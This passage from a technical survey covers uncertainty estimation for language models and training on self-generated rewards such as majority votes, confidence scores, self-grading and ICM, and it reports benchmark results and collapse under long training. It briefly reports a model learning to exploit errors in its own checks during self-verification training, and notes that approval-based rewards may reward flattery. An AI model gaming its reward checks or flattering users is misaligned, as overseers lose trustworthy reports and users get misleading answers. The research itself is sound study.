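Another approach is to sample several answers and measure how much they agree, without asking the model to judge them. If nine of ten samples give the same answer, that answer scores 90%. Developers also use agreement as a training reward, but here it is used only to score answers.

Counting agreement is easy when answers are letters or numbers. For sentences, someone has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, do this with a small language model that tests whether one sentence implies another. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. The method adds up the probabilities p(c | x) of the answers in each cluster c and computes the semantic entropy:

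SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. If these are treated as three different answers, their entropy is 0.94. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, reflecting the low uncertainty about the meaning.

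On TriviaQA, ten samples from a 30-billion-parameter model contained 1.9 distinct meanings on average when its answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Counting the meanings gave a Calibration-AUC of 79%, and semantic entropy gave 83%. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, the figures were 66% and 77%.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compared semantic entropy with P(True) on 30 combinations of model and task, again with ten samples. Semantic entropy averaged 79%, P(True) 70% and ordinary entropy 69%. P(True) improved with model size, so the gap might be smaller for stronger models.

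Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes every time, and TruthfulQA's questions invite such errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a Calibration-AUC of 51% for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA and 60% for agreement. PaLM-2's yes-or-no score did much better on the same dataset, although the results come from different models. A model may repeat a popular misconception in every sample and still recognise it as false when asked directly.

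High agreement among a model's answers can be misleading on difficult questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate, though its samples agreed less often. When at least 80% of them did agree, the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time. Ding also compared agreement with P(True) and stated confidence, but on only 50 questions, too few to show which best predicts correctness.

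The ranking of the methods also changes from model to model. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), semantic entropy had the highest Calibration-AUC on Qwen2.5-3B, at 89%. On Llama-3.2-3B it scored 69%, while a simple measure of word overlap between samples scored 84%. With 200 questions per model, even these differences were within the margin of error.

Agreement is harder to interpret for long or open-ended text. Two good summaries of a post can include different details, so samples can vary without any of them being bad. On XSum, a set of news summaries, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* found that a model's own uncertainty was higher for summaries with more word overlap with the reference, the opposite of what would make it useful as a quality score. Disagreement between different models was lower for summaries with more overlap,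 but the correlation was weak (−0.21).

A single score for a long factual answer also doesn't show which of its claims are wrong. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) raises this problem for uncertainty scores in general. Farquhar and colleagues address it by splitting the text into claims. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question three times. Semantic entropy then measures how much those answers agree with one another and with the claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method identified false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true. The method works for claims that are true or false, but not for qualities such as tone or concision.

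### Self-evaluation in newer models

Tests from 2026 confirm that self-evaluation can work very well for one model and task and fail for another. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared the yes-or-no score with length-normalised likelihood on multiple-choice questions, using open models of up to 8 billion parameters:

| Model | ARC-Challenge (science): likelihood | Yes or no | TruthfulQA: likelihood | Yes or no |
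|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 89% | 59% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | better than yes or no | worse than likelihood | 61% | 49% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | slightly worse than yes or no | slightly better than likelihood | 56% | 36% |

Training a model in step-by-step reasoning, as was done with the DeepSeek model, does not guarantee better self-evaluation. The wording of the question also mattered. Asking Qwen2.5 1.5B to audit the answer raised the score on TruthfulQA from 55% to 62%. Likelihood without length normalisation, which needs no second pass, was often the better practical choice on that benchmark.

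*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that P(True) was close to chance on questions about tables, scoring 51% to 61% across the three models tested. For a Gemini model, P(True) scored 51% even though it required asking the model again in a separate turn, while the numerical confidence the model had already stated scored 81%.

One cause of such failures is that models rate an answer more highly when the conversation presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, put identical answers to multiple-choice questions in either the model's turn or the user's. Across six open models, P(True) was on average 16 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, and expected calibration error (ECE) was 10 points higher. For GPT-5.2, both differences were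 about 8 points. The effect was larger when the models expressed their confidence with a phrase such as "high" or "very high". The bias can also make the ranking of answers less accurate. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that Calibration-AUC for judging code fell from 99% in a fresh conversation to 89% when models rated their code in the same turn.

A developer can correct for this bias at no extra cost by presenting the answer as the user's in a new conversation. Ren and colleagues' prompts already did something similar by calling it a "proposed answer", so the bias probably did not affect their results much.

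Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also come closest to the missing comparison before and after training. They measured the ECE of P(True), in percentage points, for the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2 | 65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 32 |

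The team asked about all four options of each question, only one of which is right. A model that was certain every option was true would have an ECE of 75 points, and the small Gemma model is not far from that. In all six models, self-evaluation became less well calibrated after the training that developers use to improve the models' answers. The comparison does not separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT, and it does not measure ranking.

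P(True) is harder to measure in models that reason before answering. The first token of their reply is often a marker that opens the reasoning, so reading P(True) from that token gives nothing useful. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) instead searches the reply for the token "True" or "False", but the reasoning before that token may already contain the verdict. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that once a model's reasoning includes an answer, the probability of the final answer token is heavily biased. P(True) then mostly reflects the verdict already written in the reasoning.

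A developer with some labelled answers can estimate correctness better than any of these scores does alone. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) trains a small classifier to predict whether an answer is right. Its inputs are existing scores, such as P(True) or semantic entropy, and the model's record on the most similar labelled questions. The classifier consistently beat the original scores and gave calibrated probabilities, with almost no extra computation per answer.

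Such a classifier may need new labels for each kind of task. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. When trained only on trivia, the model had a Calibration-AUC of 86% on trivia but 61% on filling in the missing word of a passage. Adding the missing-word task to the training raised the 61% to 85%. An answer key can supply the labels for trivia, but labels for summaries and advice would have to come from people or from a judge that has been checked for agreement with people.

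## Training a model on rewards it generates itself

Developers can train a model by rewarding it for giving consistent or confident answers. Such an intrinsic reward depends only on the model's own outputs or probabilities, so it needs no human labels or answer key. SLiC's hidden-state similarity is not an intrinsic reward, because it compares outputs with a target text from the dataset. In mathematics, intrinsic rewards have sometimes raised accuracy almost as much as training on the true answers. But they mainly make the model's already likely answers more likely, and in long runs accuracy has collapsed while the reward kept rising.

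### Votes among samples

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers each question many times, and the reward for an answer is

r(x, y) = 1 if y reaches the most common final answer, and 0 otherwise

If a model's eight sampled answers to a question are 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 20 and 7, the three 12s get a reward of 1 because 12 is the most common answer, and the others get 0. Training then makes the model more likely to answer 12, whether or not that is correct.

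Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, drew 64 samples per question to find the majority answer and trained on 32 of them with GRPO. They trained each model on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The table gives accuracy before and after:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9%, 40.2% | 46.7%, 83.4% | 29.1%, 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9%, 24.0% | 55.8%, 83.2% | 33.2%, 37.7% |
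| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6%, 10.0% | 48.6%, 63.7% | 30.8%, 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9%, 46.7% | 82.3%, 89.3% | 48.1%, 53.0% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, training on majority votes worked nearly as well as training on the true answers. It also did more than teach the model to always give its most common answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that on competition problems, the untrained model's majority answer across 1,024 samples was right 50.8% of the time, while a single answer after training was right 68.1% of the time.

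Some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's average output fell from 2,339 tokens to 624 after training, so the untrained model may often have reached the limit before finishing. The model's accuracy rose with training by 45 percentage points on these problems but by only 17 on the hardest.

The majority answer doesn't have to be right very often for most of the rewards to be correct. At the start of training on AIME 2024, it was right for 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong majority answer, so they correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". In the example above, if the right answer is 31, five of the eight rewards are correct, but every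 positive reward goes to a wrong answer. The share of correct rewards can therefore make the votes look more useful than they are.

Drawing more samples for a majority vote helps only if the model's most likely answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates chance errors, which more samples remove, from errors that would remain with unlimited samples. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right 40% of the time. A majority vote of nine samples is wrong 73% of the time, and a vote of 65 about 95% of the time.

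Wang and colleagues therefore update the model more cautiously when the vote on a question is split. Their method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests, but it cannot detect when most samples agree on a wrong answer. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also requires a strong consensus before rewarding an answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards every minority answer, even though one of them may be right on hard problems.

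### Confidence in each token

Confidence rewards use the model's next-token probabilities, so they can score a single answer without comparing it with others. With p_t as the probabilities at token t and n as the number of tokens, three common ones are:

token entropy: r = −(1/n) Σ H(p_t), where H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v) over all tokens v

self-certainty: r = (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t), where U gives every token the same probability

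trajectory-level entropy: r = (1/n) log π(y | x)

All three rewards are higher when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. If a vocabulary had only two tokens, changing their probabilities from 50–50 to 90–10 would raise the token-entropy reward from −0.69 to −0.33 and self-certainty from 0 to 0.51.

The third reward, despite its name, is the length-normalised likelihood, which ranked PaLM-2's TruthfulQA answers no better than chance. Training on it makes likely answers more likely, so it can improve a model only where the more likely answers already tend to be better. Another variant uses the raw sequence likelihood as the reward.

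### Written grades and predicted replies

A model can also grade its own answers in words. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a single Llama 2 70B model as both writer and judge. The reward is the grade it writes:

r(x, y) = points from 0 to 5

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces the grading prompt, which awards points one at a time. An answer earns one point for relevant information, a second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The model's answers are then sorted by grade into preference pairs for DPO, and the updated model writes and grades the next batch.

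After three rounds, the model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. The model also became better at grading, whereas a separate AI judge normally stays fixed during training. The approach has done less well on mathematics, according to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025).

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, replaces the written grade with the answer's log-probability under the current model. This makes the method easier to analyse but may leave out what makes grading useful, since a model can give a low grade to an answer to which it assigns a high probability.

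Another approach estimates how a user would respond. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, wrote sets of approving and disapproving replies, such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!" An answer's score is

s(x, y) = average log p(approving reply | x, y) − average log p(disapproving reply | x, y)

If the approving replies have an average log-probability of −12 and the disapproving ones −15, the answer scores 3. Zhang and colleagues used ten replies of each kind for each of three qualities (being understandable, being engaging and following instructions) and averaged the three scores. Because the replies are the same for every answer, this method avoids the automatic penalty that sequence likelihood gives long answers.

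Without extra training, this score matched strong reward models trained on human or GPT-4 labels across 12 benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on these preference pairs improved its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 4.45%. But the score measures expected approval, and people may also thank an assistant for flattery or a confident mistake.

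### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) labels a whole dataset at once. It looks for labels that fit together, according to a pretrained model that has had no fine-tuning. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a set of labels as

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

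Here xᵢ is a claim, such as "response A is more helpful than response B", and yᵢ is its label, true or false. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The second term prevents trivial solutions, such as marking every claim true, because A and B cannot each be better than the other. The weight α was usually between 20 and 50.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. The search starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises, and occasionally keeps one that lowers U so that it doesn't get stuck.

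Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on these labels and on labels from other sources. The human labels in the third row come from one rater per pair. The other reference labels are the true ones:

| Task | Reference labels | Accuracy with reference labels | With GPT-4o's labels | With ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking GSM8K solutions | True | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging TruthfulQA answers | True | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
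| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | Human | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | True | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM nearly matched the true labels and beat the human labels. The test labels for the third task were majority votes of four people, so noise in the single-rater training labels may explain part of ICM's advantage there. On the fourth task, people were right only 60% of the time.

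ICM's labels also worked better than true labels with enough random errors added to make them equally inaccurate. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

In the largest experiment, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, the team labelled 5,000 pairs with ICM, trained a reward model on them and used it for reinforcement learning. They compared the resulting assistant with one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. On average the two scored about the same, but the ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The evaluator was another Anthropic reward model, so the result does not show which assistant people would prefer.

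ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. It did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. A prominent but irrelevant feature can also mislead this kind of method. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) paired right and wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and made one of each pair, chosen at random, stand out, for example by adding exclamation marks or having a character in the prompt agree with it. Several label-free methods became less accurate, especially with the most noticeable features. Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about truth. They tested a method related to ICM that needs less compute, rather than ICM itself.

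### Why intrinsic rewards amplify what the model favours

He and colleagues explain the effect of voting with the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer has probability p, a full update gives it

p_new = p · e^(1/β) / [p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

Suppose a wrong answer leads with 40% and the right one is close behind with 35%. With β = 1, and each update starting from the result of the last:

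| Answer | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer in the lead | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Right answer in second place | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| All others | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |

The right answer's share falls at every step because the update doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the right answer had started at 40%, it would have risen to 93% in the same way.

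He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's probability converges to 100% if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes some progress. They call this sharpening. Actual training moves more slowly because it takes a single gradient step where the formula assumes a full update. In a test on four separate problems, with 1,024 samples per step, the same answer led throughout on each problem, and its share of the votes rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% after 50 steps.

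The proof covers majority voting. He and colleagues give a less complete argument that the same feedback occurs with most confidence rewards, and they don't analyze written grades.

TTRL raised a model's accuracy above that of its initial votes. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately could not do this, so some learning must carry over between questions. He et al. trained a model on one problem at a time, using six problems for which its most confident answer was usually wrong. On two other problems, the model went from wrong answers to right ones. Training can therefore reinforce a mistake on one problem and still improve performance on another.

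### From early gains to collapse

To see how long the gains last, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the most common one among eight samples. The model at first matched or exceeded a copy trained on the true answers, but its accuracy later fell while the voting reward kept rising.

Training with five intrinsic rewards eventually made the model worse in nearly every setting, across a range of sampling temperatures, batch sizes, KL penalties and numbers of samples. When majority voting supplied the reward, a KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even a run that combined the most stable settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

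The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using length-normalised likelihood as the reward. In 22 runs, the model grew more confident, but its most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one.

Rewarding raw likelihood made answers too short, because shorter texts tend to have higher likelihood. The two entropy rewards avoid this by averaging over tokens, but they led to repetition, because the next token is easy to predict once a phrase has begun to repeat. For example, if 100 tokens average a log-probability of −0.5 and the model adds 100 repeated tokens at −0.01, the average rises to about −0.26. Majority voting and self-certainty also degraded, but more slowly.

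Code training showed a similar rise and fall. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 6,753 programming problems. With token entropy as the reward, accuracy on new problems reached 16.6% after 30 steps. GRPO with real test cases reached 15.4% after 100 steps but was still improving, while the intrinsic rewards had stalled or declined. With self-certainty, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

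All four confidence rewards that Jin and colleagues tried cut the average output from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer and increased repetition. With GRPO, outputs were still about 5,300 tokens long. The four rewards were averaged per token, so length normalisation does not reliably prevent shortening. Self-certainty was among the more stable rewards in mathematics but declined the most here, which suggests that the choice of formula matters less than how well it suits the model and the task. Starting GRPO from a model already trained with self-certainty brought no significant benefit.

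### Why small datasets stayed stable

TTRL's benchmarks are small, which may be why its gains lasted. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, in runs of 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but those with 512 or more collapsed. Training on the 40 problems of a competition test, AMC 2023, was also stable and improved scores on that test and AIME 2024.

In a more extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers were correct, but accuracy on two other sets of problems still improved. They suggest that with so few problems, the model memorises particular answers without changing its general behaviour. With 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 after 600 steps, and with 512 it was about twice as large. That difference is fairly small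 to explain why training stays stable in one case and collapses in another, so the explanation is tentative.

Training on a small dataset preserves the model's general ability, but it does not correct any wrong answers that the training reinforces. A developer who trains on 40 customer questions might improve the model overall while making it assign very high probability to wrong answers to some of those 40.

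### The effect on quality calibration

Intrinsic rewards work only if a model's confidence already tracks the quality of its answers, and training on them doesn't create that link. Suppose a model gives its leading answer 40% probability on each of two questions, and only one of those answers is right. Its average confidence is 40% and its accuracy is 50%, a gap of 10 percentage points. After three full updates with β = 1, its confidence rises to 93% on both questions but its accuracy stays at 50%, so the gap grows to 43 points.

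Training also makes answers harder to rank by confidence. If the right answer to one question started at 60% and a wrong answer to another started at 40%, three updates would raise them to about 97% and 93%, shrinking the right answer's lead from 20 points to less than 4. A developer who estimates confidence from ten samples per question would often see all ten agree on both questions. Temperature scaling could lower the stated percentages, but it could not restore differences that the samples no longer show.

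*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly warns that confidence rewards can track correctness less and less as training continues. How soon this happens varies greatly. In one set of runs that He and colleagues designed to fail quickly, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from training on true answers, so a short run might help a developer choose a starting model. The team presents this as a test that needs no labels, but it defines collapse by how often the voting reward agrees with the true one, which a developer can check only with an answer key.

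### Checks outside the model

A reward from outside the model does not depend on the probabilities the model already assigns to its answers. A program can run code against tests, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify each step of a proof. Integrals are hard to solve, but a program can check a proposed solution numerically. He et al. argue that such rewards scale better because the checker does not become less reliable as the model improves. They cite AlphaProof, which trained on millions of mathematics problems translated into formal language.

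An external check can also correct a mistake that most of the model's answers share. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a wrong majority answer gains votes from one round to the next, and uses tools to check the answers before the vote determines the reward. But checks can miss mistakes, since a wrong program can pass a weak set of tests. The problems in Jin and colleagues' experiment came with extra test cases for this reason.

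A model can still become poorly calibrated when every answer is checked. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked the entropy of a model's predictions at important decision points during training on right-or-wrong rewards. Entropy fell for both right and wrong answers, and by the end it was lower for the wrong ones.

Self-verification, in which the model checks its own answer, is a compromise for tasks where checking is easier than solving. He and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. The model proposes an expression, then responds to a second prompt by judging whether the expression follows the rules and reaches the target.

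Self-verification led to higher accuracy than rewarding length-normalised likelihood. Around step 200, the model began to exploit errors in its own checks, but the checks then became more accurate again. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version learned with only one of the two checking prompts tested. He et al. classify this reward as external, but the model still makes the judgement, so it is safer to treat the method as self-evaluation on a task the model can check well.

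### A small set of human labels

When no program can check the answer, a small set of human labels can show whether training is still helping. In He and colleagues' experiments, the voting reward rose throughout the collapse, which could be detected only by comparing the model's answers with the true ones. A test set of 200 labelled questions measures accuracy to within about 7 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large fall and stop the run.

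Human labels can also specify which concept the model should learn. A few labelled pairs of poems could reveal the preference for the sun that ICM had no way to discover. But labels from an easier task may not be enough. Canavan and colleagues combined label-free methods with labelled examples of comparing the sizes of numbers, a simple task, but this only partly reduced errors on harder tasks. Labels from the target task would be a better safeguard, though they cost more.

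People also provide less visible guidance. Wen and colleagues told the model to judge which output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They say people would still need to write such principles and check how the model interprets them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the full training process as semi-supervised, although the search for consistent labels is unsupervised.

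### Open-ended writing

The largest gains come from mathematics, where a program can extract the final answer from each response and count how often each answer appears. Open-ended writing, such as a letter of condolence, has no final answer to compare. A method called EMPO partly addresses this by grouping answers with similar meanings and rewarding each according to the size of its group. This suits short factual answers, but in creative writing it would penalise an unusual idea simply for being unusual.

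Confidence rewards can be applied to any text, but they are risky for writing because they favour predictable wording. In training, they produced short or repetitive answers, similar to the faults that wider beam searches exposed in translation models.

Written grades, predicted replies and ICM are more promising because they are designed to assess the quality of a text instead of its likelihood. The best evidence is ICM's advantage over single human labels on helpfulness and harmlessness, since groups of people supplied the test labels. But that test only involved choosing between two existing replies. The main results on text written by the trained models rely on AI judges or reward models, which may share those models' preferences.

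These experiments also don't show whether writing quality would collapse during longer training, as mathematics performance did. The collapse in mathematics was easy to see because answers could be checked against a key. To detect one in writing, a developer would need people to compare outputs at several points during training. At the $1 per comparison assumed earlier, 500 comparisons at each of ten checkpoints would cost $5,000, compared with $64,000 for labelling a full preference dataset.
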